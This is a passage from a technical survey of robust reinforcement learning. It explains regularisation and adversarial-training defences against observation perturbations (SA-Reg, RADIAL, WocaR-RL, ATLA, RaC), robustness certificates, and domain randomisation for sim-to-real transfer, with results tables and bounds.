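The grid agent failed because it had learned a route on which a small mistake had serious consequences. It used a table of values with no neural network, so the failure did not come from a network overreacting to tiny changes. A policy can therefore be fragile because its network overreacts or because its plan leaves no room for error, and a defence against one may do little about the other.

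### Keeping the policy's output steady

*Regularisation* methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed the penalty now usually called SA-Reg, which measures how far an allowed error can shift the policy's action probabilities:

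$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the total variation distance or a quantity that bounds it, such as the KL divergence. For a robot policy that adds random noise of fixed size to a chosen torque, the penalty depends only on how far an observation error moves the chosen torque, relative to the size of the noise. For a deep Q-network, the penalty applies when an error could bring another action's estimated value close to or above the preferred action's.

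The maximum inside the penalty is hard to compute. One option is to search for the worst observation by following the slope of $D$, starting from a randomly shifted point because the slope is zero at the true state. The other is *convex relaxation*, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and returns limits that the output cannot exceed, though they are often wider than necessary. Suppose $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the network computes $x - x$ through two separate units. The output is always 0, but the simplest form of relaxation treats the two units as independent and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

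SA-Reg penalises a shift in the action probabilities whether or not it matters. RADIAL, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), also counts the harm. It uses the *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. From the limits on the network's output, it constructs a worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ that gives good actions their lowest possible probability and bad actions their highest. Leaving out a clipping step, the penalty is

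$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RADIAL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

Suppose a policy steps left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the advantages of these actions are 1 and −4. If an error can lower the probability of stepping left to 0.7, the penalty is $-(0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 4) = 0.5$. If the advantages were 0.01 and −0.04, the penalty would be 0.005. With total variation as the distance, SA-Reg's penalty is 0.1 in both cases.

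RADIAL's advantages assume that the attack stops after the current step. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, drop this assumption in a method called WocaR-RL. They train a second critic, $Q_{\text{wc}}$, to estimate the return under continued attack. Its training target after a reward $r$ and next state $s'$ is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s', \hat{a}),$$

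where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that an allowed error could cause the policy to choose there. Convex relaxation supplies this set, so the method needs no adversary and no extra episodes. The policy then receives the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WocaR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\right],$$

which favours actions that remain good if the attack continues. Suppose one path home passes right beside a bomb and another keeps well clear. SA-Reg can make the steps on the first path steadier, but WocaR-RL gives the agent a reason to take the second. The full method also includes an SA-Reg penalty with a larger weight in states where the choice of action matters more, such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong.

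### Learning the attack

The other family of defences trains the policy on false observations. Simple versions did badly. Zhang and colleagues attacked a Hopper agent at every training step, using perturbations based on its own value network. When tested without any attack, the agent scored 6, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues instead trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. Their method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), trains the agent and the adversary in turn, as RARL does. The adversary proposes a change to the observation, and the software trims the change so that the altered observation stays inside $B(s)$. Some agents used an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step.

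For each method and robot, the table covers the agent with median robustness out of 21 trained. It gives that agent's average return without an attack, then under the strongest attack found. PPO is a standard training algorithm and a successor to TRPO.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| PPO, memory | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,696 → −513 | 5,609 → −886 |
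| SA-Reg | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| ATLA, memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| ATLA, memory, SA-Reg | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The returns are negative where the attack made the robot move backwards. Memory made little difference to ordinary agents under attack, presumably because the observations in their training were always accurate. When agents were trained with an adversary, memory helped on all four robots. Combining ATLA, memory and SA-Reg gave the best worst-case return on every robot, which fits the distinction between a network that overreacts to small changes in its input and a plan that leaves no room for error. On Ant, whose observations have 111 entries, most of the improvement came from SA-Reg.

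Training with an adversary requires extra experience, and the agent may adapt too closely to that adversary, as Vinitsky and colleagues found with adversaries that altered actions. Liang and colleagues trained a Walker2d agent with a later version of ATLA and found that it hopped on one leg, which they suspect is a sign of overfitting to its attacker. The agent they trained with their own method, WocaR-RL, lowered its body. WocaR-RL needed half as many training steps as the ATLA methods on three of the four robots.

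### One set of bounds

The case for regularisation rests on a 2020 proof by Zhang and colleagues that the return lost to the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found an error in the constant and derived related bounds for RADIAL and WocaR-RL.

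Let $G = J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ be the gap between nominal and worst-case return, where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is now the agent's behaviour under the strongest attack. Let $\bar{D}$ be the total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, averaged over the states that the agent visits when nobody attacks it. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size and no advantage larger than $A_{\max}$, then

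$$\text{SA-Reg:} \quad G \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

$$\text{RADIAL:} \quad G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^{\text{wc}}}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\right] + \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

$$\text{WocaR-RL:} \quad G \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[A^\pi_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\right] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}.$$

$A^\pi_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage under continued attack. The original SA-Reg constant was $2\left(1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right)R_{\max}$, because the proof omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, an increase of 1%. Ying and colleagues' bound for observation errors gives exactly the corrected constant, assuming the widest possible range of state values.

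The SA-Reg bound is very loose. The gap can never exceed $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\bar{D}$ is below $1-\gamma$, which is one percentage point in this example. It gives a reason to reduce $\bar{D}$, but rarely a useful estimate of the loss.

The RADIAL bound explains why RADIAL works better with SA-Reg. Its first term would equal the gap exactly if the advantages were averaged over the states that the agent visits under attack. The training data come from states that it visits without an attack, so the second term covers the difference. RADIAL measures the damage that an attack does in those states, and SA-Reg limits how far an attack can take the agent away from them.

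The WocaR-RL bound adds less because, by the same identity, its first term is exactly $-G$. Moving that term to the left and halving both sides gives the SA-Reg bound again. Another inequality in the paper supports WocaR-RL better. It is a lower bound on how much one update changes the worst-case return, and it rises when the new policy favours actions to which the old policy's worst-case critic assigns high values.

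### Robustness as a constraint

Andam and colleagues then change how training uses these bounds. A designer normally picks $\lambda$ by trying several values and keeps it fixed throughout training. They instead state how much loss is tolerable, and solve

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated share, such as 10%. The true gap is unknown, so one of the upper bounds, $C$, takes its place. After each round of training, the weight changes by

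$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|)\},$$

with a small step size $\nu$. Robustness therefore counts for more while the bound exceeds the tolerance, and for less once it doesn't. In this framework, the older methods are the special case in which $\lambda$ never changes. The name of the new family is RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the first two bounds, while RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

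Unlike the theory, the software estimates $R_{\max}$ and $A_{\max}$ from recent episodes, rescales the two parts of the update to equal size, and leaves out terms for the change between successive policies. The tolerance is therefore a target that training is not guaranteed to meet. On Walker2d, the reported RaC-Radial agent trained with a tolerance of 10% and lost 17% of its return under attack. On Hopper, the tolerance was 20% and the loss was 43%. Andam and colleagues still tuned the step size, the tolerance and an upper limit on $\lambda$ by search.

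### 2,328 attackers

Most of the computing time went into the tests. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers of three kinds. Robust Sarsa (432 attackers) learns how good each action is for the victim, then searches for observations that lead to bad ones. SA-RL (600) is the learned adversary from the ATLA paper. PA-AD (1,296) learns which way to push the victim's action, then searches for a false observation that pushes it that way. Attackers of the same kind differed in settings such as learning rate. Each set of attackers took about 1,382 hours of processor time, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000.

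The table gives nominal return, then return under the worst of the three kinds of attack. "WocaR-RL" here means the worst-case critic without the SA-Reg penalty in Liang and colleagues' full method.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
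| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

On Walker2d, the SA-Reg agent had the second-highest nominal return but lost 93% of it under attack, while RaC-Radial's nominal return was about 540 points lower and it kept 83%. Adding SA-Reg improved the worst-case returns of RADIAL and WocaR-RL on all three robots, as the theory had suggested, at least for RADIAL. A RaC method had the highest worst-case return on each robot, though not always the same method. RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono did much worse than WocaR-RL with SA-Reg on Walker2d.

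For these results, Andam and colleagues picked candidates with high nominal returns, discarded those that did poorly against 40 attackers, and reported the best remaining agent, whereas the ATLA paper reported the median of 21 agents. Andam and colleagues' averages also leave out the best and worst quarters of episodes. Returns varied widely. RaC-Radial's average of 4,644 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,333, so some episodes went much worse.

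The results cast doubt on earlier evaluations, which according to Andam and colleagues used numbers such as 30, 50 or 216 attackers. An attack gives only an upper limit on a policy's worst-case return, because a stronger attack may exist. Adding attackers can lower this limit but never raise it, and a method can look robust because nobody has found the right attack. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial had a higher return than RADIAL with SA-Reg under Robust Sarsa (4,681 against 4,614), but SA-RL lowered RaC-Radial's return to 3,728 and reversed the order. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's worst case fell from 2,667 under Robust Sarsa to 1,603 under PA-AD.

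The ATLA paper contains similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested each agent with 30 versions of Robust Sarsa and between 100 and 200 learned adversaries. The SA-Reg agent on Walker2d earned 3,808 against the Robust Sarsa attacks and 2,908 against the learned adversaries. The later figure of 401 comes from a different agent, which Andam and colleagues had first selected for its high nominal return, so some of the difference may come from the agent. The comparisons within a single agent are better evidence, and they are enough to show that a small set of attackers can give the wrong ranking.

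### What a certificate guarantees

A *certificate* is a proof that no error inside $B(s)$ can do more than a stated amount of harm. Convex relaxation can provide one by bounding the value the network assigns to each action across all errors in $B(s)$. If the lower bound for the preferred action is above the upper bound for every other action, no allowed error can change the choice.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues checked how often this held for deep Q-networks they had trained with SA-Reg on four Atari games. The budget was 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest change that an ordinary digital image can record. Changes of this size cut an ordinary Pong agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The SA-Reg agent kept its 21 points, and every action it took in the test games had a certificate. Its score in those games was therefore certified too, because the game unfolds as before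 if no action can change.

This argument holds only if every step has a certificate. In BankHeist, 98.4% of actions had one, which would leave about 16 uncertified decisions in an episode of 1,000. A single changed action can take the agent to states it never reached in the test, where the certificates for the original route don't apply. In RoadRunner, only 47.5% of actions had certificates, yet the attacks did not lower the average score. The true worst case is at least as bad as what the attacks achieved and no worse than what the certificates allow, and in RoadRunner that range is wide.

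Robots with continuous actions are harder still to certify. Relaxation can show that an error changes a torque by at most 2%, say, but small changes at every step can add up and make the robot fall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this method cannot certify the return for most tasks.

*Policy smoothing*, another way to certify the expected return, adds random noise to every observation before the policy acts. If the noise in a joint reading has a standard deviation of two degrees, an adversary's shift of a tenth of a degree hardly changes the distribution of observations the policy receives, and so can hardly change the distribution of returns. More noise allows a guarantee against larger errors but also hides useful information. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between the certified return and the certified radius (the size of error the guarantee covers), and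 proposes a training method to improve it for agents with a fixed list of actions. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) aims, among other things, to maximise the error budget within which a policy is provably safe. Kwakernaak's do-nothing controller might do very well by that measure, because errors in its observations can't change its actions.

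All these guarantees hold only within the perturbation set. A Pong certificate for changes of one brightness level doesn't cover a tilted or much brighter picture, and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary agents can withstand such changes better than adversarially trained ones. A certificate also doesn't show that an action is good. If a robot's load doubles, a certified policy will still respond consistently to small sensor errors, but its response may be too weak to lift the leg.

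### The cost in nominal return

In the three-state example, a memoryless policy has to give up some nominal return to get any return in the worst case. Practical results vary more. In the ATLA paper's tests, SA-Reg cut HalfCheetah's nominal return from 7,117 to 3,632, while Zhang and colleagues found that the fully certified agent in Freeway scored 30, compared with 34 for an ordinary one. Nominal return also depends heavily on the regularisation weight. With the largest weight tried on Hopper, it fell to 1,436, less than half of what ordinary training achieved.

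Other agents lost no nominal return, and some gained a lot. On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 observations, SA-Reg raised nominal return from 5,271 to as much as 6,624. With DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, it raised nominal return on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540. As in Chen, Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary training must have stopped well short of the nominal optimum, and the penalty probably made training easier. A policy that is already close to the optimum after ordinary training is unlikely to gain as much.

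A stronger penalty can improve both the nominal and the worst-case return when the original penalty was a poor fit. Plain RADIAL lost only 26 points under attack on HalfCheetah, the smallest gap in Andam and colleagues' results, but its nominal return was only 4,054. Adding SA-Reg widened the gap to 658 points but raised the nominal return to 5,272 and the worst-case return to 4,614.

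## Domain randomisation: training across randomly varied simulators

Defences against observation errors keep one simulator and change what the agent sees in it. *Domain randomisation* changes the simulator itself, at random, from one episode to the next:

1. Choose which parameters of the simulator will vary, and a range for each.
2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every parameter. Together these values are the context $c$.
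3. Run the policy in the resulting simulator until the episode ends.
4. Use the episodes to update the policy so that its return rises, then go back to step 2.

Over many episodes, domain randomisation maximises the policy's average return over contexts drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ that the designer chooses. No adversary selects the contexts, so a simulator in which the policy does badly is weighted only by how often it is sampled.

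The choice of distribution can therefore matter as much as the choice of objective. In the earlier example of the three floors, the cautious shuffle does better on average than the brisk walk if the designer draws ice in more than about 42% of episodes and splits the rest equally between concrete and grass.

### From appearance to physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, tested the idea that if a simulator varies enough, the real world will look to a network like one more variation. They credit earlier work that varied simulators, including Sadeghi and Levine's drone, which avoided collisions in real hallways after training in varied simulated scenes. To find out whether the method could also handle a task that needs precision, they trained a network to locate an object on a table from a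 single camera image. The training was supervised, with the correct position supplied for every image, and involved no policy.

Each training image had new lighting, a slightly different camera position, up to ten irrelevant objects and new patterns on every surface. The patterns were plain colours, gradients and chequerboards, with no attempt at realism. On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

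The detectors worked best on the kinds of variation they had trained on. When Tobin and colleagues left the irrelevant objects out of training, the error on photographs containing them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Accuracy also dropped sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of surface patterns. Leaving out the random image noise made almost no difference.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the method to physics and to reinforcement learning. Their policy controlled a robot arm that had to push a puck to a random spot on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including masses, friction, the height of the table, sensor noise and the time between actions. Each part of the arm could have between a quarter and four times its usual mass, and each joint between 0.2 and 20 times its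 usual damping. They drew the masses on a logarithmic scale, so a part was as likely to be lighter than usual as heavier. A uniform draw from the same range would have made it heavier 80% of the time.

The table gives success rates in randomised simulators and on the real arm, where none of the policies had any training.

| Policy | Training | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
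| LSTM memory | Randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions | Randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only | Randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only | One simulator | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Between the two policies without memory, randomisation raised the success rate from 0 in 10 to 8 in 12. The benefit of the LSTM on the real arm is less certain, because its lead over the other randomised policies is less than twice the standard error.

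Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies with some of the parameters fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm, to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. The largest losses came from leaving out errors in timing and observation, which an adversary that only pushes on the robot cannot reproduce. The policy trained with full randomisation also succeeded 91% of the time with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck, a change that had not been simulated.

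### Training on the worst simulators

A policy can have a good average return and still do very poorly in a few simulators. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) therefore maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst cases. Each round of training draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns, which is 24 episodes at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives ordinary domain randomisation, and as $\epsilon$ approaches 0 the objective approaches the worst-case return among the simulators.

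Starting with a small $\epsilon$ made learning unstable, because a policy improves partly by repeating what worked and the algorithm discards the successful episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used $\epsilon = 1$ for the first 100 rounds and the intended value for the next 100.

They tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. These are the returns over a grid of test simulators:

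| Episodes used for training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Compared with ordinary domain randomisation, training on the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst half gave no benefit, and training on the worst 5% mostly gave worse results than training on the worst 10%, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes. Most of the improvement in the mean came from varying the simulator at all.

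EPOpt ranks episodes, although its stated objective concerns simulators. With one episode per simulator, it cannot separate a simulator's difficulty from the luck of the start, so an unlucky start in an easy simulator can count among the worst cases and a lucky start in a hard one can be left out.

In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass fixed in training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though the range was narrower than when training also varied the mass. This resembles RARL's results, in which training with one kind of disturbance helped with another.

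### Choosing what to sample

Peng and colleagues set their ranges by hand. If the policy fails on the robot, the designer has to guess which range was wrong, change it and train again.

In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) keep hand-set ranges but learn which values within them to draw most often. They run the current policy in a reference simulator with default parameters and in randomised ones. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell from the robot's movements which kind of simulator an episode came from. A group of sampling policies earns a reward for finding parameters that make the randomised episodes easy to distinguish from the reference ones. A term in their training pushes these policies apart so that they don't all propose the same simulator.

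The method clearly worked on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly. Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, where the default is 13 and weaker engines make the game harder. An agent trained with uniform sampling failed with the weakest engines, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well over the whole range. Active sampling did almost as well as training on that hand-picked range, without being told which engines were difficult. It sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and then moved to weak ones.

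When the range of engine strengths started at 6, active sampling concentrated on engines too weak to land with, and the resulting agents were useless. RARL has the same problem when its adversary is too strong. With active sampling, the researchers could at least see from the sampling pattern which part of the range to remove.

The discriminator measures how differently the robot moves, which is only a stand-in for difficulty. A robot may move differently on a slippery floor and still do the task well. On two real robot arms, Mehta and colleagues found that active sampling gave more consistent results than uniform sampling, with similar or better averages.

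Another option is to correct the distribution with data from the robot. After each test episode, Rajeswaran and colleagues gave more weight to the simulators whose predictions best matched the robot's movements. On a simulated test robot far from the centre of the original distribution, they found a good policy after 11 episodes, whereas ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. This method uses data from the test environment, so it isn't zero-shot transfer.

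### A rule for widening the ranges

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI let the policy's own success determine the ranges. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, begins with a single simulator and widens the range of each parameter for as long as the policy keeps up:

1. Measure the real robot, and set both ends of every range to the measured value.
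2. Pick one parameter at random and toss a coin to choose its lower or upper end. Fix the parameter at that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy in this simulator and record how many goals it reaches.
4. Once there are enough results for that end, average them. If the average is at or above a high threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a low threshold, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it where it is.
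5. Clear the results for that end and repeat, running ordinary training episodes from the current ranges in between.

Suppose the cube's size changes in steps of 0.1 centimetres, with thresholds of 10 and 20 goals. Training starts with every cube 5.7 centimetres wide. If the policy averages 23 goals at the upper limit of the range, that limit rises to 5.8. If the policy then averages 15, the limit stays there until the policy improves. If a wider range for friction later makes the task harder and the average drops to 8, the limit returns to 5.7. In the actual project, the cubes eventually ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

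The rule tests one parameter at an end of its range while the others are drawn at random, so it gives little information about combinations of extreme values. With 20 parameters, there are over a million ways to set each one to an end of its range, and the policy could fail in many of them without causing any range to shrink.

Akkaya and colleagues compared policies on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. They measured the width of the ranges as the average logarithm of their lengths, so an increase of 0.1 makes a typical range about 10% wider. The figures for the real hand are averages over ten trials.

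| Ranges | Width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 15 hours | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the policy trained on the hand-set ranges and the one trained on automatic ranges for 14 days, because both had the same network and training time. They did about equally well in simulation, even though those tests used the hand-set ranges, which should have favoured the policy trained on them. On the real robot hand, the policy trained on automatic ranges had five times as many successes. The other automatic rows are weaker evidence about the effect of range width, because those policies trained for different lengths of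 time.

An earlier policy, trained with ranges that OpenAI had manually tuned to its hardware over several months, averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. The hardware had changed by the 2019 tests, and the same policy averaged only 4.0. Automatic widening probably helped here because the ranges no longer had to match one particular state of the hardware.

*Domain randomisation via entropy maximisation* turns the same idea into a single optimisation problem. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) looks for the most spread-out distribution in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

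$$\max_{p}\; \mathcal{H}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge \alpha.$$

Here the entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ measures the spread of the parameters. The condition applies to the distribution as a whole, so if $\alpha$ is 80%, the policy may fail in all of the hardest simulators, provided they make up no more than a fifth of the draws.

### From a cautious policy to an adaptive one

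Wide ranges change what the policy has to learn. Suppose a drone is at a distance $x_t$ from its target height, and that this distance changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t.$$

The context is the number $a$, which depends on the drone's physics. The policy is the number $k$, which sets how strongly the drone corrects an error. Each step multiplies the error by $a - k$, so the error shrinks only if $a - k$ is between −1 and 1.

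If $a$ lies between 1.2 and 1.6, a policy with $k = 1.4$ leaves at most 20% of the error after each step. A policy given $a$ could remove the whole error in one step, but that would be only a small improvement. If $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.3, the same $k$ is still stable across the whole range, but at either extreme 90% of the error remains after each step, so halving it takes about seven steps. If $a$ lies between 0.3 and 2.5, every fixed $k$ is unstable for some drones.

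A policy with memory can handle all three cases. After one step it can compute $a = (x_1 - u_0)/x_0$ and set $k$ to match. With narrow ranges, a single compromise does nearly as well as knowing the context, and domain randomisation is robust training in the narrow sense. When the ranges are wide, the policy has to infer which simulator it is in, so it becomes a context-conditioned policy that gets the context from its own observations.

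There are two ways to build this into a robot. A separate network can estimate named quantities such as mass and friction and pass them to the policy, or the policy can have an LSTM and learn what to remember. Peng and colleagues chose the LSTM because the first approach requires the designer to know in advance which quantities matter. During training, they gave the true parameters only to the network that estimates returns, which the robot doesn't need after training.

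Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation in their Rubik's cube policy by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Once the policy had settled, the average flip took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When they erased the LSTM's memory partway through the trials, the next flip was slower, and later ones sped up again. Changing the physics mid-trial had a similar effect and also caused more drops.

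Not all of the early slowness came from unfamiliar physics. Erasing the memory slowed the hand much less than starting a new trial did, which the researchers attributed to the cube already being in a good position when the memory was erased. But erasing it did slow the hand, even though the physics hadn't changed, which is good evidence that the memory held something useful. A small network trained to read this memory could tell with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger than average, but its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60%, where guessing would give 50%. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately.

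The policy adapted only partly when a joint broke in the middle of a trial. It improved over the following flips but never quite caught up with trials in which the joint had been broken from the start. The best policy trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, but on the real hand it completed a full Rubik's cube sequence in only two of ten trials. In those trials, an ordinary solving program worked out the moves, and sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras were used to measure the angles instead, the hand completed none of the ten trials.

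Some recent walking robots receive information about the context directly. For example, the humanoid policy in *ADAPT* (2026) receives a signal about the force acting on the robot. Biedenkapp reports that policies which infer the context from recent observations have also begun to generalise on physical robots. RobustRLlib (2026), by Chen and colleagues, includes humanoid tasks and provides domain randomisation as a ready-made method alongside RARL. It groups the two methods together because both train in deliberately altered environments.

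### When theory predicts success

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which domain randomisation provably works. The setup has $M$ simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, though the designer doesn't know which. Training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return across the simulators, weighted equally. The *gap* is this policy's regret in the real environment, meaning how much lower its return is there than that of a policy designed for that environment.

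For episodes of $H$ steps, the gap is at most of the order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The *diameter* $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the best route. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long has a gap ten times as large, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the total gap grows even more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of the episode length $H$. A policy can then identify the simulator quickly and act almost optimally afterwards. A policy without memory can't do this, and in the worst case it keeps losing about the same amount at every step.

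The condition on $D$ rules out irreversible mistakes. If a robot can learn how slippery the ice is only by stepping on it, and can't get up after a fall, it may lose the rest of the episode. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$.

Part of the proof is short enough to give here. Suppose there is some policy with memory that loses at most $C$ in every simulator. The domain randomisation policy has the best average, so its average loss can't be more than $C$ either. No loss is ever negative, so its loss in any one simulator is at most $M \times C$. With infinitely many simulators, the argument uses the share $q$ of draws that closely resemble reality, and the limit becomes roughly

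$$\frac{C}{q} + L\epsilon,$$

where $L\epsilon$ allows for the remaining differences between those simulators and the real environment.

Wider ranges weaken this guarantee because a smaller share of draws falls close to reality. Doubling the ranges of ten parameters cuts that share by a factor of about 1,000. The formula limits how large the loss can be but doesn't predict its actual size, so it is compatible with OpenAI's results, where wider ranges went with better transfer. The formula also assumes that the set of simulators includes reality, and OpenAI's hand-set ranges may well have failed that condition.

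For linear systems, theorists can compare domain randomisation directly with worst-case design. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the next state is a linear function of the state and the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. An engineer estimates the system from data and then designs a controller. With a well-chosen sampling distribution, the extra cost under domain randomisation falls at the best possible rate as the data increase. A controller that treats the estimate as exact achieves the same rate.

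Fujinami and colleagues find that worst-case design does better when there is little data, because it can keep a system stable even if the estimates are rough. That is a good reason to accept a more cautious controller at first. As data accumulate, the caution helps less but still reduces performance.

*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) provides an algorithm for finding a single controller for many linear systems. Each iteration lowers the average cost over the sampled systems and keeps them stable. The controller reacts only to the current state, like the drone policy with a fixed $k$, so it has the same limit. If the systems differ too much, no controller of this kind can stabilise them all.

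### Where domain randomisation fails

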